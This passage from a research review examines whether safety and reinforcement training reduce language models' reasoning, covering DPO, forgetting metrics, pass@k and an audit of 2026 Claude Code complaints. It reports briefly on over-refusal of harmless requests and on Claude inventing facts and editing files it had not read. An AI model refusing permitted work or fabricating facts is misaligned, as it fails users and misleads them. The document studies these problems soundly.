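Commercial developers don't train this way. Huang and colleagues note that their own training used only imitation, while DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the corresponding stage of R1 and tried to improve its reasoning at the same time. Their result shows that a small amount of narrow safety data can badly damage a reasoning model's scores. This is a useful warning to anyone adapting an open model, but it isn't an estimate of how much safety training reduces reasoning in a frontier release.

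### Sudden and lasting losses in preference training

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that a model's logical ability seemed to appear and vanish abruptly as one setting of preference training changed. Some losses seemed to persist after the setting moved away from the value that caused them.

The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, let m be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the rejected answer. DPO minimises

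−ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

As Pipano, Sabach and colleagues describe it in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, DPO rewards preferred answers while penalising distance from a reference model, which is usually the starting checkpoint. A larger β normally means a stronger penalty and gentler training. When β is small, m has to grow large before the loss gets small, so the model moves further from where it started.

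Pollanen treats a larger β as more "alignment pressure", although a larger β in DPO is usually understood to keep the model closer to its starting point. The preference margins in the paper suggest that the usual reading is right. The final margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If these margins include the factor β, as the quantity that DPO optimises does, then the margins before scaling were about 2,800 and 83, and the supposedly light training at the lowest β would have moved the model much further.

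The experiment trained three base models, each with 7 billion parameters, at 13 values of β, using 200 updates of four pairs each. It tested logic with three questions: two syllogisms and one about ordering. The score is how much more probable the right answer is than a wrong one under the model, averaged over the three questions, so the model never writes any reasoning.

For Mistral 7B, the logic score was −0.23 at β = 0.006, then 0.16, −0.06, 0.04 and 0.15 at the next four settings, and −0.44 at 0.05. Pollanen interprets the positive values as a narrow pocket of logical ability. But five runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so most of the sign changes within the pocket are no larger than the variation between identical runs. Scores may really be higher in the middle of the range, but the results don't establish that they rise and fall sharply. Even inside the pocket,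 at β = 0.01, the model preferred the right answer on only one of the three questions. LLaMA 2 and Qwen 1.5 showed no pocket. The paper gives no scores for the models before preference training, so we can't tell whether any setting made a model worse at logic.

The evidence for lasting damage comes from two training schedules that both ended at β = 0.01:

| Schedule | Updates | Logic score | Format score |
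|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 throughout | 200 | 0.29 | −0.76 |
| β = 0.02, then β = 0.01 | 400 | −0.12 | −1.02 |

With five runs of each schedule, the p-values were 0.032 for logic and 0.021 for format. The paper tests three abilities, and neither result is significant after Holm's correction, which requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.017. The second schedule also trained the model for twice as long. Pollanen argues that this makes the loss more surprising, but the extra preference training could have caused it. A run of 400 updates at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. *Capability Traps in DPO*, which appears to be a later version of this work, reports lasting damage in mathematics and formatting instead of logic, so the finding about logic may not have held up.

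Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, peaked at β = 0.02, and warns that benchmarks can hide a decline in reasoning. The paper describes the logic score at that setting as strongly negative, but its table gives −0.02. GSM8K problems take several steps, so they are arguably a better test of reasoning than three questions that the model answers without writing anything. Preference margin alone is still a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, because in LLaMA 2 higher margins went with lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 settings.

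### Counting the answers a model loses and gains

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses some correct answers and gains as many others keeps the same score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore count changes from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, separately from changes from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. McNemar's test uses the same two counts, but to compare them rather than to measure each one.

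On multiple-choice questions, some answers change only because the model was guessing. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy is a, then 1 − a of its answers are wrong guesses. Each option is equally likely, so the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). For an answer to go from right to wrong by luck, the model must guess right before training and wrong afterwards. With accuracies a before and b after, the expected share of such changes is

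(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

The same formula applies to changes from wrong to right. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of the answers change from right to wrong, luck accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2% of all questions. The other 8% is real forgetting. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.

The correction assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. If both versions tend to make the same guess, fewer answers change by luck, and the correction removes some real forgetting. It can also remove too little, because a model that knows how to solve a problem may still get it right only 70% of the time. With no change in the model, 21% of such problems would go from right to wrong between two runs. Running the unchanged checkpoint twice would show how many changes to expect without training.

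Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models and 12 benchmarks. They call forgetting low if it is under 10% and high if it is over 20%.

| Training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, worst for culture and knowledge | Moderate, best in mathematics |
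| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but high for culture | Moderate to high, best in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, much data | Varies | Varies |

Larger models generally forgot less. In ordinary post-training, these models mostly lost facts about culture and general knowledge, while their mathematics and logic improved, which doesn't fit well with the flattening claim. But the improvement may not be in reasoning itself, since Harmon and colleagues think much of it comes from better instruction-following. That could hide a smaller loss from preference or safety training. They compared finished releases with their starting points, so they can't separate the effects of the different parts of training. They also sorted questions by subject, not by the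 depth of reasoning required.

Some of the apparent forgetting came from answers in the wrong format. Models trained on code sometimes refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers, or buried the answer in a Python program. The researchers used a language model as a judge to account for these formatting problems. Response length was less of a problem, since they let most models write up to 32,768 tokens and found that none needed more.

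### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers think alignment training can make models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that even companies with little interest in safety use preference training because it improves their products. It also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer, improves safety and performance.

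The examples are real, but o1 differs from earlier models in much more than safety training, and a base model is the wrong comparison for GPT-4. One commenter on the post suggests that a better comparison would be a model trained to be helpful but not harmless. The commenter doubts that leaving out harmlessness would reduce capability, and considers refusals a drawback. The post's reply is that preference training changes far more than refusals. Both could be right, since preference training as a whole could improve a model even if the harmlessness part makes it slightly worse. Testing this requires training two copies of the same checkpoint, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained models of both kinds, so the experiment is feasible. To support claims about depth, the test problems would also have to vary in how many steps they require.

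### Remedies

If the safety tax comes mainly from careless training, better methods should reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning and writing the safety examples in a style close to the model's own. The second method fits the small loss that Huang's team saw when the traces came from a related model. Some researchers have also found that shorter safety traces give a better balance between safety and reasoning. The shortest traces in *Safety Tax* did the most damage, but this may be because they were all identical and all led to refusals.

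A popular alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA makes reasoning models safe without compromising their reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours LoRA, after comparing it with training all the weights on safety data alone and on a mixture of safety and general data. Pollanen's models were trained with LoRA too, so if the losses in that experiment are real, LoRA doesn't always prevent them.

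The evidence on merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which merging was the best of several remedies for the alignment tax, though some loss remained. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. In two of their three cases, mixing in even a little of the earlier model made the later one worse. They merged only two checkpoints at a time, and suspect that their checkpoints differed more from each other than those in earlier studies.

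A remedy can also seem to work because it teaches less safety. The model that lost only 1 point after SafeChain still answered 42% of harmful prompts harmfully, down from 51%. Researchers should therefore compare remedies at equal safety by training models with each one at several strengths and plotting reasoning accuracy against the share of harmful answers. They should also plot how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

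## Testing whether reinforcement learning narrows or extends reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is meant to improve reasoning, and models usually solve more problems on the first attempt after it. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new, or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find while they lose others.

### What a model can learn from its own attempts

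In one round of RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common algorithm, then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

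If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* works out how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance for a group of G is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

When reinforcement learning scores each answer relative to others in its group, the model learns from a problem only if the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a mix in a group of eight is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and 0.8% when p is 0.001. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves fairly often.

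The same updates can make rare solutions to other problems rarer, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose a model usually tries algebra and occasionally draws a diagram. If algebra earns most of the rewards, the model will use it more on all problems, and may almost never solve one that needs a diagram.

### Estimating pass@k

To find out whether solutions have disappeared, testers compare the two versions' pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. An estimate from only k answers per problem is noisy. Testers therefore sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of these contain no correct answer, so

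pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If two of ten answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 49%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
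|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The base model takes the lead at seven attempts. If training had raised the success rate on both problems, the trained model would be ahead at every k. So if the curves cross, and not just by chance, some problems have become harder for the model, though it may still be able to solve them. If the trained model still solved problem 2 in 1% of attempts, its pass@64 would be 0.74 and its pass@1,000 almost 1.

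### Base models ahead at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of narrowing. It compares Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by RLVR. The paper uses six mathematics benchmarks and makes similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned. Both versions got the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

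The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
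| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The researchers also compared six training algorithms, apparently after 150 steps. At k = 256, three of the six scored slightly above the base model on these problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Narrowing therefore seems to depend on how long training lasts, and RLVR doesn't always cause it.

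Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains every reasoning path the trained model uses. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens on average, and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. The perplexity result is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only two problems and partly because averaging can hide an improbable step. A crucial step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token trace by less than 1%. The earlier finding that long-reasoning training barely changes which layers a model uses is consistent with reuse of existing paths, but also with new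 combinations of familiar steps.

The measure can detect a wider range when there is one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at every k.

Results at the largest k are also the noisiest. Yue and colleagues set n, the number of samples per problem, equal to the largest k on each curve, so at that point a problem counts as solved if any sample is right. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, there is a 46% chance that only one of two runs of 256 attempts will solve it.

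### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Base models may therefore look better at large k than they are.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) tested this by counting a correct answer only if its reasoning trace was also valid. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. When only the final answer was checked, the base model caught up at large k, as Yue's team had found. When the trace had to be valid too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

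There were too many traces to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one several times. Even rare mistakes matter at large k. If a base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 20 times and the judge accepts 5% of faulty traces, it will accept at least one 64% of the time. The judge may also reject valid but untidy solutions, which would lower the base model's score more. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable.

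Yue's team had done a small check of the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid trace for five problems and the trained model for four. Those models were much smaller, so the two results don't directly conflict. Guessing probably inflates base models' AIME scores, but it doesn't explain the programming results well, because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

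Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours valid traces on average, as long as valid traces lead to correct answers more often than flawed ones do. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether its trace is valid or flawed. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model solved most of the easier training problems nearly every time, but many of its traces were still flawed.

### Longer training

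The developers of ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run, suggested that earlier experiments were too short and covered too few subjects. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL.

The second ProRL model and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 of about 3,400 problems. Another 48 were solved only by the ProRL model, and 175 only by the starting model. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, z = 8.5). The starting model was not a pure base model, since it had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and could reason at length.

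ProRL's gains on a single attempt were sometimes huge. It solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring problems, compared with 12% for the starting model, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30% and the starting model 40%. Longer training can evidently let a model solve new problems, but in these tests it lost more problems than it gained.

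Wu and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, either by imitation or by RLVR. On Minerva, the RLVR copy had a pass@1 of 41%, compared with 36% for the imitation copy. But at pass@256, the imitation copy scored 67%, the original model 63% and the RLVR copy 55%. The data and the starting model could therefore support a wider range than RLVR produced.

### Loss of variety

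If a model's answers become more alike, extra attempts help less. Wu and colleagues measured this by sampling 32 answers to each problem and calculating the entropy of the final answers,

entropy = −(sum of q × ln q),

where q is the share of samples that give a particular answer. Entropy is zero if all 32 agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. After ProRL training, average entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

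Higher accuracy causes some of that fall. If a model gives two answers equally often and training makes it give the right one 90% of the time, entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.33 even if the model can still use as many methods as before. To show a loss of methods, testers would have to sort the correct solutions by method and count how many methods remain.

More varied wording does not necessarily bring more varied answers. ProRL's average next-token entropy rose even as its final answers became more alike. To restore variety, Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its token-level entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k, so a lower sampling temperature would not explain the narrowing.

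### Adding a few worked solutions

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, tries to solve the problem of groups with no correct answer. It gives a model 256 attempts at each training problem and picks some that the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The original model learns to imitate the solutions, and RLVR then continues on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The study repeats this process three times.

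Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The original models failed 538 problems in total. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 350 problems overall, which implies that they failed 38 that the originals had solved.

The worked solutions came from another model, so the result doesn't show that RLVR alone can extend a model's range. The study has no comparison with a model trained only to imitate the solutions, or with one given ordinary RLVR after the same imitation training. Some of the starting scores also look far too low, like those of the under-measured base models described earlier. One starting model got 15% on MATH500 and 0% on AIME 2024 on its first attempt, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition mathematics. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers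 that became shorter or easier to extract.

If a model fails all 256 independent attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.2%, but we can't conclude that the problem is beyond its reach.

### Whether large k matters to users

Most users read one answer or regenerate it a few times. At three attempts in the two-problem example, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 27%. Someone who needs problem 2 solved is worse off after training, but the base model solved it in only one attempt in ten. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of reasoning, not practical usefulness.

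Pass@k at large k matters when something can pick out the right answer, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. Even then, a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts to find with 95% confidence. The range of solutions a model can produce also matters to developers, because a later round of RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model still produces. A fall in pass@256 is therefore a loss for some purposes, but it can't explain a complaint that a chatbot's first answers have become shallower.

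### Learning to combine skills

The benchmarks behind the pass@k dispute mix problems of many depths, so they can't show whether training changes how many dependent steps a model can handle. Experiments on combining skills come closer to measuring this, because feeding the result of one skill into another adds steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

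Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied reinforcement learning using the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The expression (a + b) × (c + d) has a depth of two, while a + (b × (c − d)) uses the same number of operations but has a depth of three. They found that models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones. The models also solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

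However, RLVR seems to need some examples of combined skills to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts only if the model had first imitated some two-part solutions. Without those examples, training brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chains of four text transformations, such as rotating a string and then shifting its letters. RLVR alone left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on combined examples raised it to about 40%, and RLVR then raised it to about 50%. Yuan and colleagues had earlier reported that RLVR could teach a model to combine skills it already had, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its results conflict with theirs.

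The type of combination matters too. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills. The models often learned each skill well, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that learned to write simulations could combine the parts they had learned, but their success stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. That paper suggests that joining pieces of code is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning, which would explain why its models could combine skills when those in *OMEGA* mostly could not. Together, these results suggest that RLVR can extend familiar kinds of reasoning to more steps, but they give little reason to expect it to produce new strategies.

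### Required depth and training cost in ScaleLogic

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much RLVR a model needs to reach a given depth. Their problem generator, ScaleLogic, lists facts and rules about people, whose properties have made-up names. It then gives four statements, exactly one of which can be proved. To make a problem, ScaleLogic builds a proof of each statement backwards from the conclusion until it reaches the chosen depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or changing one fact or rule in each, so the model can't identify the provable statement from its form alone.

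The researchers also varied how much the logic could express. The simplest version has only if-then rules. The others add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. For each logic and maximum depth D, they trained Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, on problems of depth 1 to D. They counted the training steps T that the model needed to get 90% of new problems right, and the results fitted

T = a × D^γ.

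The exponent γ was 1.05 for if-then rules, 1.67 once "and" was added, and 2.60 for the full logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about 2, 3 and 6 times as many steps. An exponential curve, in which each extra level of depth multiplies the number of steps by the same factor, fitted less well. No hard limit on depth appeared in the range tested, but that range was narrow, reaching only 14 for the full logic. Computation probably grows even faster with depth than the number of steps does, because deeper problems tend to need longer traces.

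The exponent γ varied with the mix of training problems. For the logic with "and", it was 1.33 when training started with shallow problems and gradually added deeper ones, 1.70 with an even mix of depths, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems. The logics ranked similarly in Qwen3-8B and in a partial test of a model from another developer.

ScaleLogic's multiple-choice format avoids the usual lack of rewards on hard problems. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the answers right, so all eight attempts at a problem fail only 10% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that RLVR can learn deep problems whose answers are hard to guess. Still, most of the correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. In an audit of one trained model's correct answers, 94.6% of the statements it made were true, and its earlier statements supported the final answer in 89% of cases.

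Training also helped at depths the model had not seen, but under the full logic, models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to chance at about three times those depths. At depth 28, the 4-billion-parameter model still got 40% right. With four in ten correct and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, it was solving about 20% of the problems and guessing the rest, so depth 28 is well past its horizon. Of six larger models tested without this training, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did as well. That comparison used just 30 problems per depth, and guessing would match its score about 5% of the time. The comparison shows that specialised training can help a small model a great deal on one kind of task, but not that the small model reasons more deeply in general.

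Skills from the puzzles did carry over to other tests. The average score on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after 414 training steps on the full logic, while scores from training on the two simplest logics levelled off at around 52%. A shorter run gained 6.3 points, but there was no gain when its rewards were random or depended only on the answer format. *Spurious Rewards*, by contrast, reported gains from such rewards for another Qwen model.

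Some of this improvement may come from longer reasoning. During the shorter run, the model's traces on the puzzles grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, and the researchers had started with its thinking mode off. Running the original model with thinking on, at equal length, would show how much training added to its ability. Wang and colleagues also don't report pass@k at large k, so their results don't show whether the model lost the ability to find rare solutions as its horizon grew.

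### Losses outside the trained subject

RLVR rewards correct answers only in the subjects it covers, so a model could forget others. In the ProRL comparison, the model stopped solving 113 non-mathematical problems and started solving 39 others, but those counts don't separate subjects that training covered from ones it left out. When Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, the largest net loss at k = 256 was on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Unfamiliar subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because imitation training on the same data improved the Minerva score.

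ScaleLogic gives the opposite result. RLVR on logic puzzles raised scores in mathematics and science. But training the model to imitate correct proofs for the same puzzles cut its benchmark average from 49% to 24%, even though it then solved 97% of new puzzles. The proofs it imitated had about seven statements each, compared with about fifty in the RLVR model's own traces. The model may have learned to stop reasoning early rather than lost the ability to reason, as with the one-sentence refusals in *Safety Tax*.

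These experiments give conflicting results on whether RLVR or imitation does more harm, probably because their traces and subjects differ so much. A clearer test would use subjects left out of training and report pass@1 and pass@k separately for each subject.

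## Finding out why a released model seems to reason less

Most complaints about declining reasoning come from people using a finished product, in which many things besides the training could have changed. In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were convinced that Claude had stopped thinking properly. Anthropic eventually attributed the problem to three changes in the software around the model, not to any change in the model's weights. This explains many of the complaints, but not the best-documented one.

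### What can change under one name

A developer can put new weights behind an existing model name, although many also offer pinned versions, with dated identifiers that are supposed to keep the same weights. Even with the weights fixed, the developer can lower the default effort, keep less of the model's earlier reasoning, or reword the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends with the user's message). The servers may also round numbers differently, or a fault may send requests to the wrong machines.

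Providers often adjust their servers, mainly to save money and time. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to find better ways of grouping requests, splitting the model across processors and storing earlier calculations, with different settings for different workloads. As the hardware experiments showed, changes like these can alter individual answers through rounding. They need not make answers worse on average.

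Users also change what they ask for. Someone who succeeds with ten-step tasks will probably try thirty-step ones. If the model still completes each step correctly 98% of the time, its success rate on that person's tasks falls from 82% to 55%.

### The Claude Code audit

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, filed a complaint on GitHub with far more data than usual. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary, describes the complaint as an audit of her own machine. A copy posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, credits the data to benvanik's own work and the analysis to Claude. The complaint covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file.

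Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. In early March it stopped including the text of the reasoning, but each reasoning block still carried a signature, a long string of coded characters. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. The audit therefore estimated the length of hidden reasoning by multiplying the signature's length by about 0.38. The median reasoning length fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February.

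Claude's behavior also changed. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. By late March the user was interrupting it 11.4 times per thousand tool calls, up from 0.9.

### What Anthropic admitted

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered the default effort to medium.

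Some users had already set the effort higher. Cherny read five transcripts from one of them and confirmed that every request had asked for high effort. But Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user whose transcripts Cherny had read still got poor results.

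On 23 April the company published its full explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It names three causes:

- On 4 March, a day later than in Cherny's account, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Most users kept the new default despite notices about it, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
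- On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker to resume. This should have happened once per session. Because of a bug, it happened again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in its final reply. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

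The bug that deleted reasoning is the clearest example of a product losing depth while its model stays the same. It got through code reviews and automated tests, partly because two unrelated experiments kept Anthropic's staff from reproducing it. The evidence on the word limit is weaker because Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or the margin of error. If it ran many evaluations, a drop in one could be chance, though seeing the drop in two models makes that less likely.

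Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits the report only if "models" means the weights, because the lower default was a deliberate trade of some quality for speed. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, users got no advance notice of the changes, but Cherny and the April report both describe a message in the program announcing the new default.

*The Claude Code Nerf* blames subscription economics. The audit's March usage cost $400 in subscriptions and would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's list prices. But list prices include a profit margin, so they don't show what Anthropic pays to run the model. Cost probably played some part, since the April report mentions making users' limits last longer as one benefit of medium effort, but the report gives delay as the reason for both the lower default and the deletion of old reasoning.

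### The decline began too early

The audit's main decline came before any of the three causes in Anthropic's report.

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median reasoning (characters) | Files read per edit, by week | Changes by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 | 21.8, then 6.3 | None named |
| Late February | 720 | 2.8 and 3.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking (9 February) |
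| 1 to 5 March | 560 | 2.5 | Medium effort by default (3 or 4 March) |
| 12 March to 1 April | 600 | 1.6 to 2.2 | Reasoning fully hidden; deletion bug (from 26 March) |
| 16 to 20 April | No data | No data | Word limit |

The estimated length barely changed after the default effort dropped. This makes sense if the user had already chosen a higher setting, and the audit's author did tell Cherny that the decline persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. The estimated length also barely changed when Claude Code began hiding reasoning, which supports Cherny's statement that hiding it changed only the display. The deletion bug overlapped with the audit for only a week, and the word limit came after the audit ended.

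The most likely explanation for the February drop is the release of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking. The baseline ends the day before that release, so the audit may be comparing two models rather than one model at two times. The audit doesn't break down its results by model or setting, which would have helped settle this. A loss of ability is much less likely, since METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, although the margin of error was wide.

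The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded the day after the report that the complaints were based on real problems but that the models were not to blame. This is right about the three causes named in the report. But adaptive thinking depends on the model's estimate of how hard a turn is. Cherny had written that his team was investigating adaptive thinking, and the April report doesn't mention it as a cause.

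### What the audit could not show

The audit measures how much Claude wrote, how often it read files and how annoyed the user became, but not Claude's success on a fixed set of tasks. The user's work also changed over the same period. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March the user was running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and some agents were starting others.

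The baseline is also small. It has about 1,160 edits, a total implied by its 72 edits to unread files being 6.2% of all edits, while each of the two later periods has more than 14,000. Reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, both rated good in the audit. That drop is proportionally as large as the later one from 6.6 to 2.0, for which the audit's explanation is shallow reasoning.

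Claude had deleted the January logs, and February's look incomplete too. The two-week baseline period alone implies about 16,000 tool calls, but the audit counts fewer than 1,600 requests to the model in January and February combined. The audit's reported 80-fold rise in requests between February and March therefore can't be trusted.

The length estimates also need care because the readable text may be only a summary of Claude's reasoning. McCanna claims this in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, and says that the signature contains the encrypted reasoning. The correlation of 0.971 may therefore be between the signature's length and the summary's length, and Claude may have written far more than 2,200 characters. If the signature contains the full reasoning, its length could be a better measure of how much Claude reasoned than the text's length, provided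 that Anthropic didn't change the encoding. The logs still included the text in late February, so anyone who has them can check whether signatures and text shrank together.

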